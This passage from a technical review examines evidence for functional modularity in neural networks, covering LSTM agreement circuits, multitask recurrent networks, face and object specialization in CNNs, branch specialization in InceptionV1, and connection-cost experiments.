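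The results matched the prediction. When the two subjects differed in number, the networks scored above chance on the outer verb but below chance on the inner verb when it was farther from its subject, which suggests that the stored number of the outer subject interfered. When the inner verb was closer to its subject, they made many errors on it but stayed above chance. Errors almost disappeared when the dependencies came one after the other. Italian speakers had similar difficulties but stayed above chance even in the hardest case, so the comparison does not establish that people use the same mechanism.

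Almost any lesion does some damage, so correctly predicting an unusual failure is stronger evidence than a lesion alone that the number units have a specific function in the intact network.

It is less clear whether two number units and a syntax unit make a module. They meet several of the conditions that Béna and Goodman list: they carry out one part of a larger task, gates shield them from irrelevant input, and the network handles agreement over short distances without them. But the lesion tests measured only agreement, so they don't show whether the same units also help with something unrelated. Although the circuit is a clear case of specialization, it is much weaker evidence that the whole network divides into modules, because it contains only three of the 1,300 units and provides little information about how the others are organized.

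The circuit also reuses the same unit for different nouns, whereas Csordás and colleagues mostly failed to find reuse with their weight masks. In an Italian sentence equivalent to "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the unit stores the grammatical number of "son", returns to its resting level after "says", and then stores the grammatical number of "friend". This is compatible with the mask results because the LSTM that learned addition twice received its two pairs of numbers through different neurons, while all the words of a sentence enter and leave a language model through the same ones.

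### Many tasks in one simpler network

In the other line of work, researchers train one network on many tasks and examine which units each task uses. It began with *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (Yang, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019). According to *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024), Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 related tasks and found that its units fell into clusters. Silencing one cluster impaired performance on all the tasks that involved a particular computation and left other tasks unaffected. The network could also perform some new tasks without further training if it received a combination of the rule signals for tasks it had been trained on.

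Driscoll and colleagues used 15 tasks of the same kind to investigate why the lesions had such selective effects. In MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, waits until the stimulus has gone, and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to sort stimuli into categories, combine evidence, or respond at once. A fixation signal indicates when to wait, and a separate rule input for each task indicates which one to perform.

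The networks are simpler than LSTMs. Each unit's activity h changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + noise)

where u is the input, W_in and W_rec are the weights from the inputs and between the units, b is a constant, and τ sets the speed of change. The activation function σ is usually softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive.

Both studies measure a unit's part in a task by its task variance, which is the variance of its activity across stimuli. The variance is high if the unit responds differently to different directions and zero if it responds identically to all of them. Driscoll and colleagues calculate it separately for each period of a task, such as the stimulus, memory and response periods, and divide by the unit's largest variance. A unit with variances of 4, 2 and 0 in three periods would score 1, 0.5 and 0. The scores show in which periods a unit's activity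 varies most, but not how much the network depends on the unit, and they miss any unit that contributes a constant signal.

The experimenters then grouped units with similar scores. One group varied mainly during the response periods of tasks that require an immediate response, and another during the response periods of tasks that require a response from memory. Other groups varied with stimuli or during memory periods. The pattern was similar in networks trained with 48 combinations of design settings. Trained networks also resembled each other more than they resembled untrained ones, so the inputs and the design alone do not explain the pattern.

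Lesions supported the grouping. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, it disrupted the response but left the processing of the stimulus almost unchanged. Silencing a cluster associated with "anti" stimuli left activity in MemoryPro nearly intact. The training did not reward such separation, and every unit could connect to every other. But the six detailed examples all come from one network of 128 units, and in two of them Driscoll and colleagues combined neighbouring clusters. They acknowledge that the boundary between clusters depends on an arbitrary threshold.

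### How the activation function affects clustering

Whether units form visible clusters depends on the activation function. In networks whose units could only be positive, each unit varied in few task periods (sparse task variance). This was not true of networks that used tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. Task periods were nevertheless related to one another in similar ways in both kinds of network, and Driscoll and colleagues conclude that the tanh networks contain comparable clusters that do not line up with individual units. The method of Yang and colleagues cannot detect such clusters.

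The reason is partly geometrical. Two computations interfere least if their patterns of activity are orthogonal, which means that multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. If activity can't be negative, the sum is zero only when no unit is active in both patterns. With tanh, which can be negative, two units can have activities (1, 1) in one computation and (1, −1) in the other, so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0 even though both units are active in both computations. Softplus never reaches exactly zero, but the training also penalized activity, which pushes idle units close to zero.

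An analyst recording from individual units could therefore find modules in one of these two kinds of network and none in the other, even if both computed in much the same way. So failing to find modules by clustering units is weak evidence that a network lacks functional modularity.

This explanation does not account for the LSTM's number units, because their outputs can also be negative. Each LSTM gate acts on one memory cell, which may make it easier to store a feature in a single cell and protect it there. Neither study of agreement tested this.

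### Modules as patterns of dynamics

Driscoll and colleagues therefore describe modules by how activity changes over time. They look for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that would not change if the inputs stayed constant. Activity near a stable fixed point moves towards it, and activity near an unstable one can move away. A dynamical motif consists of a recurring arrangement of these points and the flow of activity around them, which together carry out a computation.

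For example, the networks remember a direction using a ring attractor, a ring of fixed points with one for each direction. Activity stays near the point where the stimulus left it. During the memory period, the ring lies in a part of the activity space that the output weights do not transmit to the output. When the fixation signal ends, the ring rotates into a part that they do transmit, and the network responds. The lesion to the delayed-response cluster had its effect by preventing this rotation.

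To test whether two tasks share a motif, the experimenters mixed their inputs in steps of 5%, from entirely one task to entirely the other, and located the fixed points at each step. If the relevant points moved smoothly and kept the same stability, they counted the motif as shared. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, activity moved toward different points while the stimulus was on, but both tasks then used the same ring. Two tasks that involved comparing the categories of two stimuli also shared their fixed points. For an "anti" task with a delayed response and a "pro" task with an immediate one, the relevant point jumped partway through the mixing, so the test gave no evidence of a shared motif. The test can miss shared motifs, because a different way of moving from one input to the other might have avoided the jump.

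This is better evidence of reuse than similar activity alone, and a learning experiment strengthens it. The experimenters trained networks on two tasks that together contained the parts of MemoryAnti, then trained only the weights from the new rule input. The networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks trained beforehand on all 14 other tasks. Without earlier training on an "anti" task, learning was slow and variable. For some tasks whose motifs were unlike any others, this method worked less well than training the full network.

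Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs between tasks, so limited capacity doesn't explain the reuse. Csordás and colleagues' networks, by contrast, duplicated an addition when they had spare weights. The most likely explanation for the difference is again the wiring, since all 15 tasks use the same inputs for stimuli and the same outputs for responses. Driscoll and colleagues also suggest that the motifs are modular because the tasks were, and the experimenters did build the tasks from a small set of parts. The results don't show whether a network would divide up a problem that lacked such obvious parts.

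A motif is a different kind of module from a cluster of neurons. In a softplus network, an experimenter can switch off the units that implement a motif, but in a tanh network a motif may involve nearly all the units, so removing a few would disturb several motifs at once.

### Clusters that come from the inputs

Units can also be active together simply because they receive the same input. Clusters based on activity might then show how inputs enter the network but little about any division of labour. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, traced clusters back to their source and found that shared input partly explains them.

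Recurrent networks were trained to decide which of two noisy stimuli had the higher average. The correlation between every pair of units over time, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity, was then used to search for the grouping of units with the highest Q. This grouping had four modules. Two carried the running difference between the stimuli, and the other two were associated with the fixation signal.

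Lesions to the first pair of modules confirmed that the network reads its decision from these units, but did not show that the modules perform different computations. When the experimenters cut the connections from one module to the output layer, accuracy fell almost to zero on trials where the first stimulus was higher and did not change on trials where the second was higher. Cutting off the other module had the opposite effect. This pattern makes the modules look highly specialized, but it could arise because the task has only two possible answers. If each module mainly supports one answer, the network will give the other when that module is disconnected.

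Modules of this kind were already present before training, when all the weights were random. Tanner and colleagues traced them to the weights from the inputs, and simple algebra shows why. If unit i receives weights wᵢ from several independent noisy inputs of equal variance and averages of zero, its input-driven activity is wᵢ · x, and the correlation between two units is

corr(i, j) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (|wᵢ| |wⱼ|)

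which is the cosine similarity of their weights. With two inputs, units with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a correlation of 0.99, while units with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a correlation of 0.22. Random weights will always make some units more alike than others, and a clustering algorithm will put those units together. When the experimenters sent random noise through the input weights, cosine similarity predicted the correlations almost perfectly (r = 0.99).

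The connections between units weaken this effect without removing it. Grouping units by their input weights alone gave a Q of 0.33 when applied to the activity of a trained network performing the task, far above the values for 1,000 random rearrangements of the same groups. The similarity of two units' input weights had a correlation of 0.51 with the similarity of their activity, accounting for about a quarter of the variance. The modules formed by the inputs followed the current value of each stimulus, and the recurrent connections turned these values into the accumulated difference that the decision requires.

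The objection therefore applies most strongly to studies that only find correlated units. It is weaker against Driscoll and colleagues, who also compared trained with untrained networks and lesioned their clusters. But selective lesions don't fully answer it, because some of their clusters varied mainly with one of the two stimulus channels. If those units are simply where that channel enters the network, silencing them would impair every task that uses the channel. The delayed-response cluster is harder to explain this way, because tasks with and without a delay receive their stimuli through the same channels.

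Input weights can also perform part of a network's computation. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained simple recurrent networks on five tasks that involved choosing between goods. When they removed all the recurrent connections, the networks could no longer choose, but the units still carried information about the value of each offer. The learned input weights had stored the preferences and approximated the multiplication of quantity by probability. A cluster that follows the input weights of a trained network may therefore reflect something the network learned.

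### Later studies of multitask networks

The networks of Battista and colleagues also give mixed evidence of modularity. A network trained on all five tasks combined a shared core with specialized groups of units. Most units that responded to the tasks carried several variables at once, and clear one-variable units appeared only after the researchers selected the most strongly tuned ones. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, by Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), likewise describes both specialized and mixed clusters in a 12-task network whose units communicated by brief pulses.

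Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, recorded from mice that compared two tones and reported after a delay whether they matched. In one region of the frontal cortex, the same pattern of activity held the first tone in memory and later held the animal's choice. Recurrent networks trained to reproduce the recorded activity had clusters of units, and silencing these clusters disrupted either sensory processing or memory. The study used only one task, and the networks copied activity that was already clustered, so it is weak evidence that training on tasks produces clusters by itself.

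These clusters need not be structural modules. In *Growing Brains* (2023), Liu, Khona and colleagues note that units in ordinary recurrent networks can group by function without strong connections inside each group. Training with a wiring penalty aims to produce those connections. They also warn that functional groups can depend on the current inputs, so a cluster found with one set of stimuli may not persist with another.

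## Convolutional networks trained on two tasks or built with branches

Lesions are easier to interpret when one network has learned two known tasks. Faces and objects are a natural pair, because the human brain has a region that responds selectively to faces but apparently none for cars or spiders. Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019), in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, used CNNs to ask whether recognizing both well requires processing them separately.

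### Faces and objects in one network

They first trained two separate copies of VGG16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers. One learned to name 1,000 people from 300 photographs each, and the other learned 600 object categories from 500 photographs each. To test whether the two networks had learned interchangeable features, they recorded activity in each network's second-to-last layer and trained a simple classifier to sort new images from it. The new images covered ten new people and ten new object categories, with ten images of each, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

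The face network's features gave 100% accuracy on faces and 50% on objects. The object network's features gave 88% on objects and 65% on faces. Each set of features worked much better on its own task but was still quite useful for the other.

Dobs and colleagues then trained single networks on both tasks at once. These networks shared their early layers and then split into two paths, one per task, at one of seven points chosen to test where sharing began to reduce accuracy. The loss was significant only when the tasks shared all the convolutional layers, and even then it was under 2 percentage points on objects and under 1 on faces. A network that shared every layer except the last reached 94.0% on faces and 55.4% on objects, compared with 94.6% and 57.2% for the separate networks.

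One network could therefore do both tasks almost as well as two separate networks. It might have learned features that suit both tasks, or it might have divided internally, with some filters used for faces and others for objects. The 2019 study left this open, and Dobs and colleagues answered it in 2022 by lesioning filters. Miao and Dobs (2025) reused the 2022 network in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* and describe the method. The network had learned to recognize 1,714 people and 423 object categories. For each task, the experimenters found the 20% of filters in a layer whose removal did the most harm. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, so 20% is about 100 face filters and 100 object filters.

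The lesions indicated distinct groups of filters for the two tasks, most clearly in the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers did more general visual processing. In the last layer, removing the face filters lowered accuracy on faces from 92.5% to 30.5%, and removing the object filters lowered accuracy on objects from 52.3% to 21.2%. (Miao and Dobs give the first drop as 59.8 points, but their accuracies differ by 62.1.) Accuracy on faces was still far above chance without the face filters, so the other 80% of the filters also carry a lot of information about identity.

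These two drops are only half of a double dissociation. Any network has a top 20% of filters for each task, even if the same filters serve both, and a large drop on the task used to choose them partly results from how they were chosen. The evidence that the groups are separate comes from the other two measurements, the effect of the face lesion on objects and of the object lesion on faces. Miao and Dobs do not report these measurements, but they cite the 2022 lesions as confirming that the groups are distinct.

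### What the result says about optimization

The experiments support the claim that training tends to separate the two tasks, even though nothing in the training rewarded the network for doing so. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in the MIT News article *An optimized solution for face recognition*, where she says the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". To show that separation is the better solution, someone would have to compare the network with one of the same size that had to use the same filters for both tasks.

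Besides needing different features, the two tasks also have separate outputs and separate image datasets. Csordás and colleagues found that small networks duplicated even a simple addition when the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, so some separation between faces and objects might appear whatever the tasks were.

In 2019, Dobs and colleagues planned to compare faces with categories such as cars, for which the brain has no known region. The 2022 study extended the method to other visual categories and found varying degrees of segregation. Segregation is therefore not unique to faces, which supports the idea that training generally tends to produce it. But if a network also separates categories that the brain does not, optimization alone can't explain why the brain has the particular regions it has.

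Later work found mixed evidence that the same network is brain-like. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied illusory faces, such as those people see in everyday objects. They compared five versions of VGG16, trained on different combinations of tasks, with recordings of human brain activity. Only the version trained to both identify faces and categorize objects relied on features such as eyes when it classified these images as faces. Its overall match to the recordings (peak correlation 0.13) was no better than that of a network trained on objects alone (0.14).

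### Retraining after a lesion

Miao and Dobs also tested whether the network needs its specialized filters by switching them off and retraining it. In some runs they switched the filters off only at the start of retraining, so that the filters could recover, and in others they kept them off throughout. Accuracy returned to its original level even when both the face and object filters stayed off. The intact network depends heavily on these filters, but a network of this design can learn to do both tasks without them.

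When the lesion applied only at the start of retraining, the network usually came to rely on the old filters again. Removing the original object filters after retraining did about as much harm as removing them before it. The face filters regained their role more fully when the network retrained on both tasks than on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between the tasks pushes a network back towards specialized units.

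It is less clear how the network recovered when its face filters stayed off. After it had relearned faces without them, removing the object filters harmed object recognition about as much as it had originally. Miao and Dobs infer that the network had not repurposed the object filters for faces. But those filters could have come to process faces as well as objects, and measuring how removing them affected face accuracy would have tested this directly. Miao and Dobs also did not identify which units had become responsive to faces, so the network may have formed a new specialized group or spread the task across many filters.

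### Face-selective units before training

Baek and colleagues found units in untrained AlexNets that respond selectively to faces, so selectivity alone is not evidence of learned specialization. Scrambling the parts of a face reduced these units' response to about the level for other objects, which shows that they respond to more than isolated parts. A classifier trained on the activity of 465 such units from one untrained network detected faces about as well as one trained on every unit in the layer.

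Faces are not unique in this respect, since untrained networks also had units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Classes with more of these units tended to have simple shapes, and their images tended to produce more similar activity in the layer (r = 0.59). A face has a simple, regular layout, so random filters can distinguish it from most other things.

Baek and colleagues then trained the networks on three sets of images. Selectivity for faces fell after training on ImageNet, both with recognizable faces removed and in its original form, which has faces in its photographs but no face class. It rose only when they added a set of face images. Even then, the trained networks had fewer face-selective units than untrained ones, although they detected faces better. Baek and colleagues conclude that training sharpens the strongly selective units and eliminates the weakly selective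 ones.

The lesion design of Dobs and colleagues partly addresses this problem. It selects filters by how much worse the network identifies people without them, regardless of what the filters respond to. The network was trained to tell 1,714 people apart, which is much harder than distinguishing a face from a flower or a chair. A filter that responds to faces but doesn't help identify anyone would not rank highly.

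The lesions cannot show why particular filters became face filters. Those filters might already have responded to faces by chance, and training might have strengthened that response. Baek and colleagues also found that the number of face-selective units in a layer of AlexNet did not differ significantly between filters, so no filter had an obvious advantage before training. This makes the chance explanation less likely, at least if VGG16 behaves like AlexNet. Comparing each face filter in the trained network with the same filter before training would test it directly.

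### Identity and expression

If networks always separated different tasks, they should also use different features to recognize a person and to read that person's expression. *Challenging the Classical View* (Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues, 2023) tested a traditional theory of this kind, in which the brain's identity pathway discards information about expression and its expression pathway discards information about identity.

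They trained one CNN to recognize 1,503 people and another to recognize seven expressions, then froze both. They then trained a single added layer to read out either identity or expression from the frozen features, using new photographs of 70 people who each showed all seven expressions. They trained this layer on two viewing angles and tested it on a third. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained network, a network trained to classify images of land use, and the raw pixels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the deepest features of each network.

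| Source of features | Identity | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on identity | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| Network trained on expression | 20.2 | 53.4 |
| Network trained on land use | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| Untrained network | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| Raw pixels | 6.3 | 20.4 |
| Guessing | 1.4 | 14.3 |

Neither face network discarded information about the other task, and in both this information became easier to decode in the deeper layers. Transfer from identity to expression was strong. Transfer from expression to identity was weaker than it first appears, because the network trained on expressions did worse on identity than the network trained without faces. Some of the transfer therefore comes from general visual features.

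The two tasks still did not use the same features. For each layer, Schwartz and colleagues found the five directions of activity that varied most between people and the five that varied most between expressions. They measured the overlap as

overlap = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos²(θᵢⱼ)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between identity direction i and expression direction j. The overlap is 5 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are completely orthogonal. It decreased from layer to layer in all three trained networks.

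Two random sets of five directions would also overlap less in a layer with more features (25/n on average, for n features), so a decrease with depth is not conclusive. Comparing networks of the same design avoids this problem, and the overlap was larger in the land-use network than in either face network. This suggests that training on faces helps to separate identity from expression. Schwartz and colleagues argue that to identify a person regardless of expression, a network has to distinguish the aspects of an image that come from the expression, and so learns something about both.

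Identity and expression coexist in one network along increasingly separate directions. The tanh networks of Driscoll and colleagues showed that directions can be separate without separate units. Schwartz and colleagues did not lesion any units, and they trained each network on only one task. The separate face and object networks of Dobs and colleagues showed a similar partial transfer, but a single network trained on both tasks divided its late filters between them. A network trained on both identity and expression might also divide its filters.

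### AlexNet's two halves

In the experiments on faces and objects, all the filters in a layer could contribute to both tasks. Some CNNs instead contain branches, which are sequences of layers that run in parallel and cannot exchange information until they rejoin. A branch is a structural module built in by the designer, but its function is learned during training.

The earliest known case is AlexNet. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split its first two layers into halves so that they could train it on two graphics processors. The halves were not connected until after the second layer. Nobody assigned them different functions, but the first-layer filters in one half became mostly black-and-white edge and stripe detectors (Gabor filters), while those in the other half came to detect broad patches of colour.

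In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that this division reliably reappears when AlexNet is retrained, when the first few layers of other networks are split in two, and when the training images come from Places, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. AlexNet also has later split layers, but the pattern there is subtle. Each half contains dozens of small clusters of related neurons, and the researchers were not confident that they were seeing more than noise.

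### Curves in one branch of InceptionV1

Clearer cases come from InceptionV1, an image classifier with nine blocks of four parallel branches each. The branches differ in number of channels and filter size. Voss and colleagues examined the 5 × 5 branch, which has the largest filters and is the smallest branch in most blocks.

In the layer called mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the 256 channels, and it contains all nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus coloured regions. In the next layer, mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 channels and contains all 30 curve-related features, such as simple curves, circles and spirals. If features landed in channels at random, the probability that all 30 would fall in this branch is

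C(96, 30) / C(480, 30) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k channels from n. The same calculation for the nine colour detectors gives about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Voss and colleagues report looser bounds of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁸. They chose these categories after looking at the features, which makes some striking pattern more likely to turn up, but no plausible number of alternative categories would make the curve result an accident.

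Filter size, rather than branching, could still have caused this. A curve takes up more space than a short edge, so a larger filter may detect it better. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b have similar features at the same scale. If filter size alone determined where features form, the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a should also contain curves, and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does. Filter size therefore isn't the whole explanation, though it may still influence where curves form. AlexNet avoids this confound because its two halves have filters of the same size.

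### Why branches specialize

Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback process as an intuition, which they did not test. If one branch happens to start with slightly more curve fragments in its first layer, its second layer can build curve detectors more easily than the other branch can. Once those detectors form, training favours more curve fragments in the first layer because the second layer can use them. Related features would accumulate in one branch because they depend on shared information that the other branch cannot supply.

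This process would explain why features separate into groups, but chance would determine which features end up together. The same division between colour and black-and-white keeps recurring, so Voss and colleagues looked for its origin in networks without branches. Perhaps the neurons of an ordinary network already form two groups with weak connections between them, and adding branches only places each group in its own branch.

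The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 have no branches. Singular value decomposition split the absolute values of the weights between these layers into a sum of simpler patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern gives every neuron in both layers a score, and neurons with similar scores tend to have similar connections. The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to follow spatial frequency, or how fine the detail is. The results were similar for networks trained on ImageNet and on scenes.

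The second pattern suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. The researchers built a small network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches did seem to divide this way. One had fine black-and-white patterns, another had medium, mostly black-and-white ones, and the remaining two had medium and coarse coloured patterns. A correct prediction is better evidence than the decomposition alone, although it comes from a single small network.

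The decomposition has two weaknesses. First, it finds a largest pattern in any table of weights, even if the groups that pattern distinguishes are strongly connected, and Voss and colleagues report neither the strength of the connections between the groups nor a comparison with shuffled weights. Second, a table of absolute values has no negative entries, so its largest pattern can score one group higher than the other but cannot give them opposite signs. Colour neurons would also stand apart if they simply had stronger or weaker connections overall. Subtracting average values first would reduce this problem, but the researchers do not mention doing so.

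Their claim about plain networks also concerns only a grouping in the first two layers, where edge and colour detectors are simple enough to recognize by eye, and not the modularity of CNNs as a whole. Filan and colleagues measured whole stacks of convolutional layers and found that most of the small CNNs they trained were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Both findings could be correct, since they cover different sets of layers.

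### Later layers of InceptionV1

In deeper layers, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what a branch does. To address this, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity by combining a few features from a long list. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, which can involve many neurons. Bozoukov trained one autoencoder for each of the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels, and could use only 32 of them in each reconstruction.

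Bozoukov then measured how much of each feature's direction lay in the neurons of each branch. In mixed4a, the 5 × 5 branch seemed to specialize in complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suggested. In mixed4b and mixed4c, it had features for animals in particular positions, such as facing left or right. In mixed4d and mixed4e, it instead had features for particular kinds of animal, including dogs. Colour features in mixed4d lay largely in a branch with 1 × 1 filters. He also traced a path from features for left-facing and right-facing animals, through a general animal feature, to features for dogs' legs and white fur, by switching off features in one layer and observing the next.

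The evidence is thinner than for the curve features. Bozoukov presents selected examples and doesn't classify all the features, so we can't compare the number of specialized features with what chance would produce. The size of the effect is also uncertain. He reports that about 40% of the general animal feature's norm, or length, is in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4c, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. A random direction would have about an eighth of its squared length in that branch, which corresponds to about 35% of its length. If the 40% refers to length rather than squared length, the feature is barely more concentrated there than a random direction.

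Bozoukov also finds similar features in branches with the same filter size across several layers, and he takes this as a sign that specialization is consistent. The same result would be equally expected if filter size determines which features a branch learns, an explanation that Voss and colleagues tried to rule out.

### How far a branch is emergent

The designer sets the boundary of a branch and training determines only its function, as with a built-in expert in a mixture-of-experts transformer. A specialized branch is therefore little evidence of whether a network would form such a boundary on its own. The specialization is still a result of training, because separate branches do not always specialize. In Béna and Goodman's two-part networks, specialization appeared only when the features of the task were meaningfully separable, and it was more likely when the network had very limited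 resources. The later layers of AlexNet are split into two large halves but show no clear division of function between them.

Voss and colleagues also judged what a branch does mainly from the patterns that excite its neurons. They did not switch off a branch to see which classes the network could no longer recognize, so their evidence shows what the neurons respond to more than how the network uses them. Dobs and colleagues identified face and object filters by lesioning, and the architecture did not separate these filters in advance. The filters are therefore closer to emergent modules, although the experimenters still supplied the two tasks.

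## Changing the training conditions to see when modules form

Examining a finished network can reveal modules but not what caused them, so experimenters have changed one condition at a time and compared the resulting networks. The earliest of these experiments used simulated evolution rather than ordinary training.

### Goals that change

Simulated evolution keeps a population of networks, changes them at random and makes more copies of those that perform best. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon used it to compare a fixed goal with goals that changed over time but always combined the same sub-goals. In one task, the input was a "retina" of eight pixels, and its left and right halves could each contain a pattern of interest. A network might first have to report whether both halves contained one and then, after the goal changed, whether at least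 one half did.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) summarize in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* that evolution under a constant goal usually produced non-modular networks. Even a network that started out modular soon gained connections that improved its performance but reduced its modularity. When the goals changed, networks evolved one module for each sub-goal, and evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules after each switch.

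A small linear example illustrates why this could happen. Suppose a network computes two outputs, each a weighted sum of two inputs, and its goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The two weights for each output must add up to 1, so weights of ½ and ½, which mix the inputs, work as well as weights of 1 and 0, which keep them apart. If a second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), the only solution to both goals connects each output only to its own input.

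On the retina task, no network can satisfy both goals at once, because they sometimes require different answers to the same image. But a network with separate detectors for left and right only has to change how it combines them when the goal switches. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching leads a population to a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, which also suggests why populations evolve much faster when goals switch in this way than when the goal is fixed.

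Parter and colleagues looked for the same effect in nature and found that bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. This is only a correlation, and nobody knows how many natural environments change in a way that preserves the sub-goals organisms face.

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, propose that modularity can evolve even when goals don't change. In their account, one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, for example in different parts of the body. Modules arise because they let a new pattern evolve without disturbing the old ones.

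### A cost on connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. Networks performing the retina task had to report whether both halves contained a pattern. In one condition, selection depended on performance alone. In the other, it also favoured networks whose connections had a smaller total squared length, although this penalty influenced selection only 25% of the time. Each condition had 50 trials, with populations of 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

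The table compares the best networks from each trial. The last two rows come from additional trials, in which Clune and colleagues took networks that performed perfectly and switched them to the other goal.

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| One neuron that solves the left half and one that solves the right | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
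| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks with perfect performance throughout this range, so selection for performance alone does not favour modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular, which is why penalising connections leads to modularity.

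Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on where the neurons are. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modular networks. Clune and colleagues also tried changing the networks' goals. At its strongest, this raised modularity about as much as the connection penalty did, but the effect weakened when the goals changed too slowly. Combining changing goals with the penalty raised modularity further.

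As another control, Clune and colleagues gave networks a task with no natural parts, detecting whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost still raised modularity, though less than on the retina task. A connection cost can therefore create structural modules that match no sub-task, so a high Q value alone doesn't show functional modularity. Similarly, the networks that memorized noise images became clusterable without any sub-tasks to separate. The split between left and right inputs is better evidence of functional modularity, but it appeared in only about half of the trials.

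These networks also had at most 14 hidden neurons, used whole-number weights, and evolved by random mutation, so the results may not carry over to ordinary training. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 simulation by Jacobs and Jordan in which a preference for short connections increased modularity in networks that learn, but a later study could not reproduce the effect with other learning rules.

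### A wiring cost in recurrent networks

In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues added a connection cost to the training of recurrent networks. They used brain-inspired modular training, a method that Liu, Gan and Tegmark had introduced earlier in 2023. The experimenters place the hidden neurons on a grid, here 20 by 20, and minimize

prediction error + λ (Σ |w| + A Σ d |w|)

where w is a weight, d is the distance between the two neurons it connects, and λ and A set the strength of the penalties. The first sum is the ordinary L1 penalty. The second covers only connections between hidden neurons and makes long ones more expensive than short ones. Setting A to zero leaves plain L1 training, and setting λ to zero removes both penalties.

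The penalty alone can leave a network stuck with long connections, because moving a function across the grid through small weight changes would disrupt the function. The method therefore also swaps the positions of two neurons, along with all their connections, when this lowers the penalty. A swap doesn't change the network's output.

Liu and colleagues trained the networks on the 20 cognitive tasks of Yang and colleagues and grouped neurons by task variance, as in the earlier work on multitask networks. They then tested whether neurons in the same functional group were also close together on the grid. They measured the share of isolated neurons (those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours) and the average spatial size of the groups, and compared both with their values in 10,000 random rearrangements of the network's important neurons.

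Only the networks trained with both the distance penalty and swapping were significantly more compact than their rearranged copies. Networks trained with L1 or no penalty looked like random arrangements. The distance penalty did not harm performance. At the same sparsity, it gave lower error than L1 on the 20 tasks. The two penalties gave about the same error when the neurons lay along a line or the network learned a harder set of 84 tasks.

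The L1 networks could contain tightly connected functional groups even though they look scattered on the grid. Without a distance term, a neuron's position is an arbitrary label, and rearranging the neurons would change neither the training error nor the penalty. To find out whether the distance penalty creates groups with strong internal connections, the experimenters would have to compare the weights within and between groups in all three kinds of network, for example with Q. The original comparison also adds the distance penalty and the swapping together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

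### Two built-in modules with a narrow link

Béna and Goodman instead split their network into two halves themselves and varied the conditions to see when the halves would specialize in different digits.

Their formula for Q follows from counting connections. With n neurons in each half, there are 2n² connections inside the halves and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). If the same connections were random, half would fall inside. The difference is

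Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q depends only on the fraction p, not on the number of links. At p = 0.11, each half of 25 neurons still has about 69 links to the other half, although it needs to send only one bit. With 100 neurons per half, the same Q allows 1,100 such links. This helps explain why a Q of 0.4 did not produce strong specialization.

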